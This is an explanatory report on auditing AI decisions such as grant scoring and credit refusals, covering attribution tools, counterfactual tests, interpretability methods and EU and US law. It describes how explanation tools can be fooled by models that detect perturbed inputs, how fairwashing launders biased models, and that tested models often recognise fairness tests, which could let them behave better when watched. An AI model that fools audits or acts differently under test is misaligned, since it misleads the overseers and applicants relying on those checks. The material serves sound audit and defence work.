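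With an open model, the funder can keep all of the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to do this with the company's open models. A funder that wants an auditor to read the reasoning should choose such a model before the call opens. If it uses a closed model, it should at least turn on the reasoning summaries and label them as summaries in the record.

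### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

A decision-maker can use a separate tool to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, instead of asking the model for its reasons. This is called feature attribution, and two well-known methods are LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

LIME approximates the model with a simple formula that should hold for inputs similar to the applicant's:

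1. The software makes several hundred copies of the application and removes different parts from each at random.
2. The model scores every copy.
3. The software gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It finds the simple formula that best matches the weighted scores.

The result might be score ≈ 44 + 9 × (work plan) + 5 × (city's letter) + 3 × (university), where each bracket is 1 if that part is present and 0 if it is missing. With every part present, the formula gives 61. LIME selects a formula g that makes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible while keeping g simple. Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's score for it, and π(z) is its weight.

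SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the parts of the application one at a time and records how much the score changes, then averages the changes over every possible order. For part i, the contribution is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of parts, v(S) is the score with only the parts in S, and the sum covers every set S that doesn't include i.

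Suppose an application scores 50 with neither its work plan nor its university, 58 with only the work plan, 54 with only the university and 61 with both. The work plan adds 8 points if it is added first and 7 if it is added second, so its contribution is the average, 7.5. The university adds 4 or 3, so its contribution is 3.5. Together they account for the 11 points between 50 and 61. With 20 parts there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the contributions from a sample.

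Both tools measure what the model does with different inputs, which makes them better evidence than the model's own account. But the results depend on the user's choices. To remove a work plan, the user could delete it, leave only its heading or substitute an average one, and each option could change the contribution calculated for the university. LIME's formula may also fit the model badly, especially if two parts of the input matter only in combination.

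### Innocent explanations for a biased model

A decision-maker can exploit the choice between explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if her income had been twice as high. If both are true, the bank can mention only her income, which gives her no reason to complain of discrimination.

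A developer can also build a model that makes these tools give false explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited the fact that the tools' altered copies often look unlike real data. Their system classifies each input as real or as one of the copies, then applies a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to the copies. LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless rule, so they report harmless reasons.

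A dishonest funder could do the same by taking ten points off every complete application from certain universities but scoring applications with missing passages fairly. An auditor can find the rule that switches between the two by reading the code if it is in ordinary program code, but not if the funder has trained it into the model's weights. The auditor would then have to test the model with complete applications that it can't distinguish from real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack.

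Another form of deception leaves the model unchanged and replaces only the explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) named this practice and introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for simple lists of rules that agree with most of a model's decisions but treat groups more equally. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a model approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women. A list of rules that approves 62% of the men and 58% of the women could still agree with 92% of the model's decisions. The decision-maker can then present the list as a summary of how the model works. LaundryML can also produce innocent-looking explanations for individual decisions.

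Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that explanations that make an unfair model look fair also work for people who weren't in the data used to create them, and even for other models. Checking an explanation against new cases therefore may not reveal that it is misleading. They propose calculating how fair and how unfair an explanation could look while still agreeing closely with the model. If that range is wide, an auditor learns little from the explanation the decision-maker chose.

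### Proving that a tool computed the explanation correctly

If the model is secret, the applicant can't run LIME herself, and the funder could invent a result. *ExpProof* (2025) addresses this by having the model's owner commit to the model and give a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation is correct. It uses versions of LIME whose results are easier to prove, and demonstrates the method on neural networks and random forests, which combine many small decision trees.

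For the flood-sensor application, such a proof would have to cover the choice of altered copies, the committed model's score for each copy, and the formula LIME fitted to those scores. As with the score, the funder shouldn't be able to choose the seed or change the settings afterwards, or it could rerun LIME until the formula left out the university.

This is expensive for a large language model because each copy needs its own run. At the speed Solberg measured for Sable with 16,384 tokens, proving the 500 runs needed for a single explanation would take about 55 hours on one GPU and cost about $140, whereas proving the score alone costs 28 cents. The calculation is much smaller for a lender with a small model and twenty numbers per customer.

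A valid proof would stop the funder from inventing an explanation or computing it with a different model, but it wouldn't make LIME's approximation any better. If the formula fits the model badly, the proof shows only that the software calculated the formula correctly. The funder could include the size of the error in the proof so that the applicant's auditor could reject an explanation that fits poorly.

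A proof wouldn't stop the attack by Slack and colleagues either. If the committed model treats real applications and altered copies differently, LIME will correctly compute an innocent explanation from the copies, and the proof will be valid. Proving two runs with different universities on the cover page, as suggested earlier, would be harder to defeat because both applications are complete.

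## Testing which inputs and internal features changed the output

A counterfactual test runs a decision again with one thing changed to see whether the output changes. The test doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning, so it still works when that reasoning leaves out the real cause.

For the flood-sensor application, the auditor would proceed like this:

1. He keeps the model, prompt, rubric and settings exactly as they are in the decision record.
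2. He makes two copies of the application that differ only in the name of the university.
3. He runs each copy many times with different seeds, because chance affects the score.
4. He compares how often each copy reaches the pass mark of 65.

Suppose the funder's software had lost the table with the applicant's work plan. The auditor restores it in both copies of the application, which brings the application close to the pass mark. It then passes 92 of 200 runs (46%) with her own university on the cover page and 122 of 200 (61%) with a more famous university.

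The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.61 × 0.39/200), or about 5 points, so the true difference is probably between 5 and 25 points. If the name had no effect, a gap this large would appear in about one test in 400.

The auditor would learn very little from running each copy once. With these pass rates, a single pair of runs gives the same result for both universities 49% of the time, and favours the less famous one 18% of the time. To detect a smaller gap, such as the 3.7-point religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, he would need almost 3,000 runs of each copy.

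The result shows that the university's name changes this application's chance of passing under this model and prompt. The application fails 54% of the time with the applicant's own university and 39% with the famous one, so at least 15 of every 54 failures, or 28%, would have been passes with the famous name. These rates don't show whether her failure was one of them, so they don't establish that she lost the grant because of the name.

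The auditor also can't conclude that the funder's model favours famous universities in general, because the name might have the opposite effect on other applications. To find out, he would have to repeat the test on many of them. He doesn't know why the name matters either. The model may associate the famous university with better laboratories, which could be relevant under the rubric, or simply with prestige.

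### Counterfactuals as explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining decisions to people by telling them which different inputs would have changed the result. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with £45,000. In general, the explanation states that a system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

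The customer learns which facts the decision depended on without needing to understand the system's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues want this to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The ideal explanation describes the smallest change that would have altered the decision, but they often prefer to give several explanations because the person may not be able to make the smallest change. For example, the flood-sensor applicant can rewrite her work plan before the next round, but she probably can't move to another university.

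If a language model samples its answers, the explanation has to be about probabilities, for example, that another university would have raised her chance of passing from 46% to 61%. The explanation also describes only the model, so the bank's statement about £45,000 can be true even if people with higher incomes are no more likely to repay their loans.

### When changing one thing is misleading

An application can have two faults that are each enough for a refusal. Suppose the flood-sensor application has a thin work plan and an unrealistic budget:

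| Version | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 0% |
| Better work plan | 0% |
| Better budget | 0% |
| Better work plan and budget | 80% |

An auditor who changes one thing at a time would conclude that neither fault matters. The auditor has to test combinations of changes, and their number grows quickly. Ten possible changes give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all.

A real fault in an application can also hide a bias in the model. If the budget alone is enough for a refusal, changing the university has no effect, even if the model would have rejected a sound application from the same university. The auditor should also try changing the university's name on applications that are close to the pass mark.

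Some inputs can't realistically change alone. The university's name may also appear in the applicant's email address, her letters of support and the description of her laboratory. If the auditor changes only the cover page, the model might lower the score because of the inconsistency. If he changes all of these passages, he is testing the effect of the laboratory as well as the name. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing related facts together, such as a person's income and career, so that the result describes a realistic situation.

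People's names cause a similar problem. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of race from that of social class, because names suggest both. Removing the name doesn't remove all signs of identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another study in which the text of anonymised CVs still revealed demographic identity.

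The choice of changes also affects the result. An auditor who tries 20 changes that make no difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance of at least one. A funder that wants to look fair can report only the changes that had no effect. To prevent both, the tester should commit to a list of changes beforehand, publish every result and use a stricter threshold when the list is long. With 20 changes, a common correction requires a result that chance would produce only once in 400 tests, so the 15-point gap would be borderline. The applicant should be able to add changes to the list, since she may suspect something that the auditor hasn't considered.

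### Audits of hiring, lending and reviewing

Economists have long tested employers by sending them invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

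Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave the same answer to both candidates in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which checks whether such an uneven split could be due to chance, gives (|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443), or about 186, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

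| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points (positive favours White names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14, not significant |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, even one from the same company.

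Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five more recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. To see what the test could detect, the researchers planted biases of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. The results therefore make large biases unlikely in these models but don't rule out small ones.

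The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions in the ranking, so a funder that has a model compare applications side by side should shuffle them. The models gave equal ranks to candidates with identical CVs every time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the CVs also differed in quality, the models said this 2% of the time. A model might behave better when a test is obvious, so auditors should use applications that look like real ones.

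Even a careful audit can give a misleading result. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black candidates. The effect almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the different applications the two groups had received.

Averages can hide rare but serious effects. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined almost a million summaries that language models wrote of 1,073 CVs under different names. Changing the name rarely had an important effect, and the summaries differed mainly in their assessments of the candidates. An employer who reads only the summary could reject someone for reasons that aren't in the CV.

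*Prestige over merit* (2025), the test closest to the funder's case, gave models the same manuscripts to review with randomly chosen author names and institutions, or with none. It also cites one audit in which models favoured economics papers from elite institutions, and another that found the same for machine-learning papers. A funder that uses a language model therefore has good reason to test the effect of the university's name before the call opens.

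In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and its decision differed in only 22 pairs. They also examined what happened inside the model, which an ordinary audit would not have done.

### Presence is not influence

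An auditor with the weights can read the model's activations (its intermediate numbers). One tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether an application comes from a famous university. If the probe's predictions are usually right, the activations contain that information, but the model might not use it for the score.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test of two features, which are patterns in a model's activations that often correspond to a concept. Both features were related to green, looked much alike, and became active when researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was for the codes programmers use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the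 answer to the code for blue.

To learn whether a feature affects a decision, the auditor has to change the feature and see whether the decision changes. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between a model's activations for Black and White names, then added multiples of it while the model processed an application. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for White-named applicants into refusals. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect. Subtracting the difference rarely turned refusals into approvals.

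The researchers conclude that testing outputs isn't enough. However, the experiment is weaker evidence of actual discrimination, because no real application would produce a difference 40 times the normal size. Changing the name itself, which produces a difference of the normal size, changed the decision in only 22 of 1,500 pairs.

In a second experiment, another AI model searched for instructions that would make Gemma treat the two groups differently. The most effective instructions never mentioned race but told Gemma to consider names and regions. With these instructions, Gemma approved 38% of White-named applicants and 10% of Black-named ones. A good audit result therefore applies only to the prompt the auditor tested, and a funder that changes its prompt needs a new audit.

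### Tracing an answer through the model

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to trace the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million features. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls the result a replacement model.
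2. They ran a prompt through the replacement model and recorded which features were active. They also recorded the difference between its activations and the original's as an unexplained remainder.
3. They calculated how strongly each feature affected later features and the next token, then removed the weak connections. This produced an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps leading to the answer.
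4. They labelled the features by reading texts that activated them, and grouped those with similar meanings.
5. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced a group of features, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it output "Sacramento".

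The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. Blocking one route may not change the answer if another is sufficient, as with the application that had two faults.

In principle, the auditor could use such a graph to check whether features related to a university's prestige contribute to the score of 61. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs showed a small fraction of what the model was doing. The flood-sensor application is also much longer than the Dallas prompt, at 10,000 tokens compared with about ten words.

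The 2025 graphs also didn't explain attention, a serious gap for the funder because attention is how a name on the cover page can influence a score many pages later. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention to the graphs.

### Newer methods

The most useful successor for an auditor is probably the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026. It identifies words that the model is inclined to produce, now or later, even if they never appear in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the central formula:

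J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

h stands for the activations in one layer of the model, and h_final for those in the last layer, at the same token position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h would alter h_final. The researchers average this derivative over 1,000 texts to get J, which reflects what the activations generally do rather than their role in any one text. To read a layer, they multiply its activations by J and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens describe what the layer contains.

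Researchers can also swap two words inside a model by measuring how strongly each is present and exchanging the amounts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

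The patterns that the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. But it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

It isn't clear which of these tasks grant scoring resembles. If the lens shows "prestige" while the model reads the cover page, and swapping that word for a neutral one raises the score, the auditor has strong evidence of a bias. Finding nothing wouldn't rule out a bias, because the lens doesn't cover all of the model's activity and its basic version misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

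*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy describes the model's activations in ordinary text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in one layer's activations.

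In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a calculation with a software tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A similar check could reveal that an AI judge in a prediction market had relied on what it learned in training instead of the evidence it found.

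The descriptions often contain false details, such as sentences that weren't in the prompt, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them with other methods.

The coverage figures for these methods measure different things, and none is the share of a decision that the method explains. The quarter is the researchers' own estimate of how often attribution graphs were useful, the tenth is an amount of activity, and the 60% to 80% is a measure of how well a system reconstructs numbers. To find out how much the university's name matters, the auditor still needs to change the name and rerun the model. The internal methods may then help explain why.

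### Which tests each form of access allows

| What the verifier has | Changing the inputs | Examining and changing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, prompt and rubric | Any test, with enough computing power | Any test, with enough computing power |
| A model that answers queries | Tests the operator accepts | None |
| A secret model in a TEE | Tests the operator agrees to run inside | Possible if the operator agrees to run them inside |
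| A proof of one output | None | None |

Published weights allow the most tests, although publishing them also makes it easier for applicants to tailor their applications to the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of free software for making attribution graphs of popular open models. Anthropic has also released code for the Jacobian lens, and *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model. The auditor still needs the funder's prompt and rubric, because without them he would be testing a different decision.

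If the auditor can only query the system, the funder can limit the number of queries, refuse applications that look like tests, or treat the auditor's requests differently. The auditor should therefore submit some test applications through the same channel as everyone else. Only the provider of a rented model can examine its activations.

A TEE could give the auditor more access without revealing the weights. The auditor and the funder would agree on a test program, and remote attestation would show that this program had run on the approved model. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype already runs standard test questions this way, and testing pairs of grant applications would be similar. In principle, the program could also change activations inside the TEE, but it should release only summary results, because detailed activations might reveal information about the weights.

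A funder that offers only proofs would have to prove extra runs with changed inputs. The auditor should choose the changes and supply the random numbers. Otherwise, the funder could run many tests and prove only the favourable ones.

Current proof systems aren't well suited to testing long applications this way. Sable works only for open models, which the auditor could rerun for less money, and the flood-sensor application is too long for FlashProve. A short loan application might be within FlashProve's limit, and at its reported speed, proving the decisions on 200 pairs would take about an hour on one GPU.

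## What the law requires a decision-maker to show

Most of these tests need the decision-maker's cooperation, which a funder or bank with something to hide won't give. What a rejected applicant can legally demand depends on where she lives and the kind of decision.

### A refused phone contract

The leading European ruling arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company argued in court that it could keep its method secret, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK little more than a score and a statement that it had weighted certain facts about her equally.

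The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that this was enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what she should get:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her age, address and sex
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to hand over the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the explanation was true. There was good reason to check, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK indicated very good credit, although the company had actually judged that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

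The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet must give her a concise explanation that she can understand, however complex the calculation is. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not meet this requirement.

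The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Vienna court, not the CJEU, must decide the dispute. The ruling also binds other national courts that face the same question.

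### The rights behind the ruling

The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Several of its articles work together:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 12(1) | Information in a concise, intelligible form and plain language |
| 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Telling people about automated decisions and the logic involved, even if they don't ask |
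| 15(1)(h) | Giving people this information when they ask |
| 15(1) and 15(3) | Access to their personal data, and a copy |
| 22(1) and 22(2) | No fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents |
| 22(3) | For decisions that rely on a contract or consent, the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision |

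The flood-sensor funder rejects every application that scores below 65, with no human review, so its rejections would probably count as fully automated if the GDPR applied to it. The applicant would still have to show that losing a grant affects her as significantly as a refusal of credit, which the GDPR gives as an example. She might also face the objection that the decision was about her university's project, not her.

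If the funder had a person review every score, as Bicakci recommends, the decision would no longer be fully automated. The applicant would probably get a better decision but might lose her right to an explanation of the model's part in it.

### When the method is a trade secret

A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. According to the CJEU, it must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally ruled out access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

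The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy under Article 54, and Article 58 lets the authority demand all the information it needs for its work. It can also demand this information from companies that process data for the decision-maker, which could include the provider of a rented model.

If the company had committed to its formula before calculating the score, the authority could also check that the company had not submitted a more defensible formula written for the hearing.

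### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list. Research grants don't clearly fall within any of the listed fields.

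Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically while it runs. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but they don't have to be a full record of each decision. For example, a bank could probably comply without storing the random seed, and an auditor might then be unable to repeat the decision.

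Six months is also short compared with how long a dispute can take. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the 2019 Austrian judgment and the CJEU's ruling.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, has to provide the explanation. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right also covers decisions in which a person relied on the AI's output. It could therefore help people whom the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions don't protect.

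Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are in *Article 113* of the amended Act:

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
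|---|---|
| GDPR rights to information and explanation | In force |
| AI Act logging for Annex III uses, such as credit and hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act logging for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act right to an explanation (Article 86) | Not expressly postponed, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 |

It is unclear whether Article 86, in the last row, applies yet. The exceptions reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* don't include it, so it should have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part of the Act. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. A rejected borrower could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had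 wanted to. For now, the GDPR is a safer basis for a request.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough.

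The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. If the age of the borrower's car counted against him, the lender has to tell him so, even if he can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

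But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The borrower then learns what counted against him but not how much longer he would need to stay at his address, and the CJEU expects a fuller explanation than this.

A traditional scoring system adds up points for each factor. The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons from these points. The lender can look for the factors on which the borrower fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The numbers here are invented:

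| Factor | Borrower's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 30 | 12 | 32 | 14 |
| Payment history | 25 | 33 | 8 | 41 | 16 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Income ranks first in one comparison and payment history in the other. The lender would probably name both, so the choice of comparison makes little difference to the borrower. But a language model that reads a whole loan file doesn't assign points to each factor. The lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution with a tool such as SHAP, whose results also depend on what the lender compares the borrower with.

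ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how precise the reasons have to be. A bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a steady income because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether to give "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as the reason. The journal advised against giving either unless it was the actual reason, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

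In a circular published in the Federal Register (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give accurate reasons for a refusal and may not use an algorithm that is too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. Another circular, CFPB (2023), covers lenders that use AI and choose their reasons from the checklist in the regulator's sample forms.

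The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The 2022 circular had only described the regulator's policy and created no legal duties, so the duty in Regulation B remained in force. In July 2026, ABA Banking Journal still treated that duty as binding. But lenders can no longer rely on the circulars to predict how the CFPB will treat a model that nobody can explain.

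Regulation B stopped recognising the "effects test", also known as disparate impact, on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. Statistics showing that a model rejects more applicants from one group are therefore less useful now under this regulation. A test that changes only the applicant's apparent race may still be useful, because it can provide evidence that the lender treats similar people differently.

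### Human review in Colorado

Colorado's new law extends beyond credit refusals to businesses whose automated systems materially influence important decisions about people. The state adopted detailed rules for it on 19 November 2026 (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The business must give the person additional information about an unfavourable decision within 30 days. The person can ask for the personal data the business used, have errors corrected and request a human review.

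A business can refuse the review if doing it wouldn't be commercially reasonable, but the business has to support that claim with specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement while a lawsuit continues.

Rights to correct data and get a human review are useful even if nobody can explain the model. If the funder's software lost the table with the flood-sensor work plan, the applicant could see that it was missing from her data and ask a person to read the complete application.

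### What technical records can supply

None of these laws requires a receipt from a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof, but such evidence can help a decision-maker meet some of its duties:

| What the law demands | Evidence that helps | What the evidence lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used | The stored input, with hashes and an intake log | Which data made a difference |
| The procedure actually applied | A commitment to the model and rubric, and a receipt, rerun or proof | An account that a layperson can follow |
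| The principal reasons for refusing credit | Counterfactual tests on the model that ran | A fixed rule for which changes to try |
| Human review | The original application and the full decision record | The reviewer's own judgment |

The score CK received indicated good credit, but the phone company had acted on an assessment that indicated the opposite. If Dun & Bradstreet had signed each result when calculating it, she or the authority could have compared the signed result with the one in her letter. A cryptographic proof could also have shown that the secret formula, applied to her data, gave that result.

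She could not have learned from either one why she was refused the phone contract. A regulator can use a receipt containing hashes to establish which model ran, but the person affected is entitled to a reason she can understand.

The GDPR and the American credit rules cover decisions that affect individuals. A trader who disputes how an AI judge settled a bet would probably have to rely on the market's contract, so the contract should give the trader a right to the prompt, the evidence and the output.

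### Checking whether the stated reasons are true

The research on models' written reasoning shows that an explanation can meet every formal requirement and still give the wrong cause. The Vienna court raised a similar concern, arguing that the right to information would be "meaningless and useless" if companies could give incorrect information. It asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself.

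The CJEU requires an explanation of what the company actually did, including any difference between the score CK received and the real assessment, but it didn't endorse the expert's list of scores as something she must get. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court that receives the trade secrets should verify the explanation. The CJEU's answer covers how much of the secret material the person may see, but not how to test whether an explanation is accurate.

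American regulators have addressed the technical problem more directly. In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate these approximations, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The CFPB didn't say in the circular how to validate them, and has since withdrawn it. However, the CFPB commentary still requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that copies a language model's own explanation into its letters without testing it therefore takes a legal risk.

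A regulator could test such letters with existing methods. It could take 200 refusals, replace the facts cited in each letter with values typical of approved borrowers, and rerun the model several times on each file. If a letter cites both income and payment history, the regulator should change them together, because either alone might be enough for a refusal. If the model still refuses the application, something not mentioned in the letter is enough to cause a refusal, and the lender has probably left out a principal reason.

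An approval would be weaker evidence that the letter was honest, because enough extra income can outweigh a bias. So the regulator should also change the facts the letters never mention.
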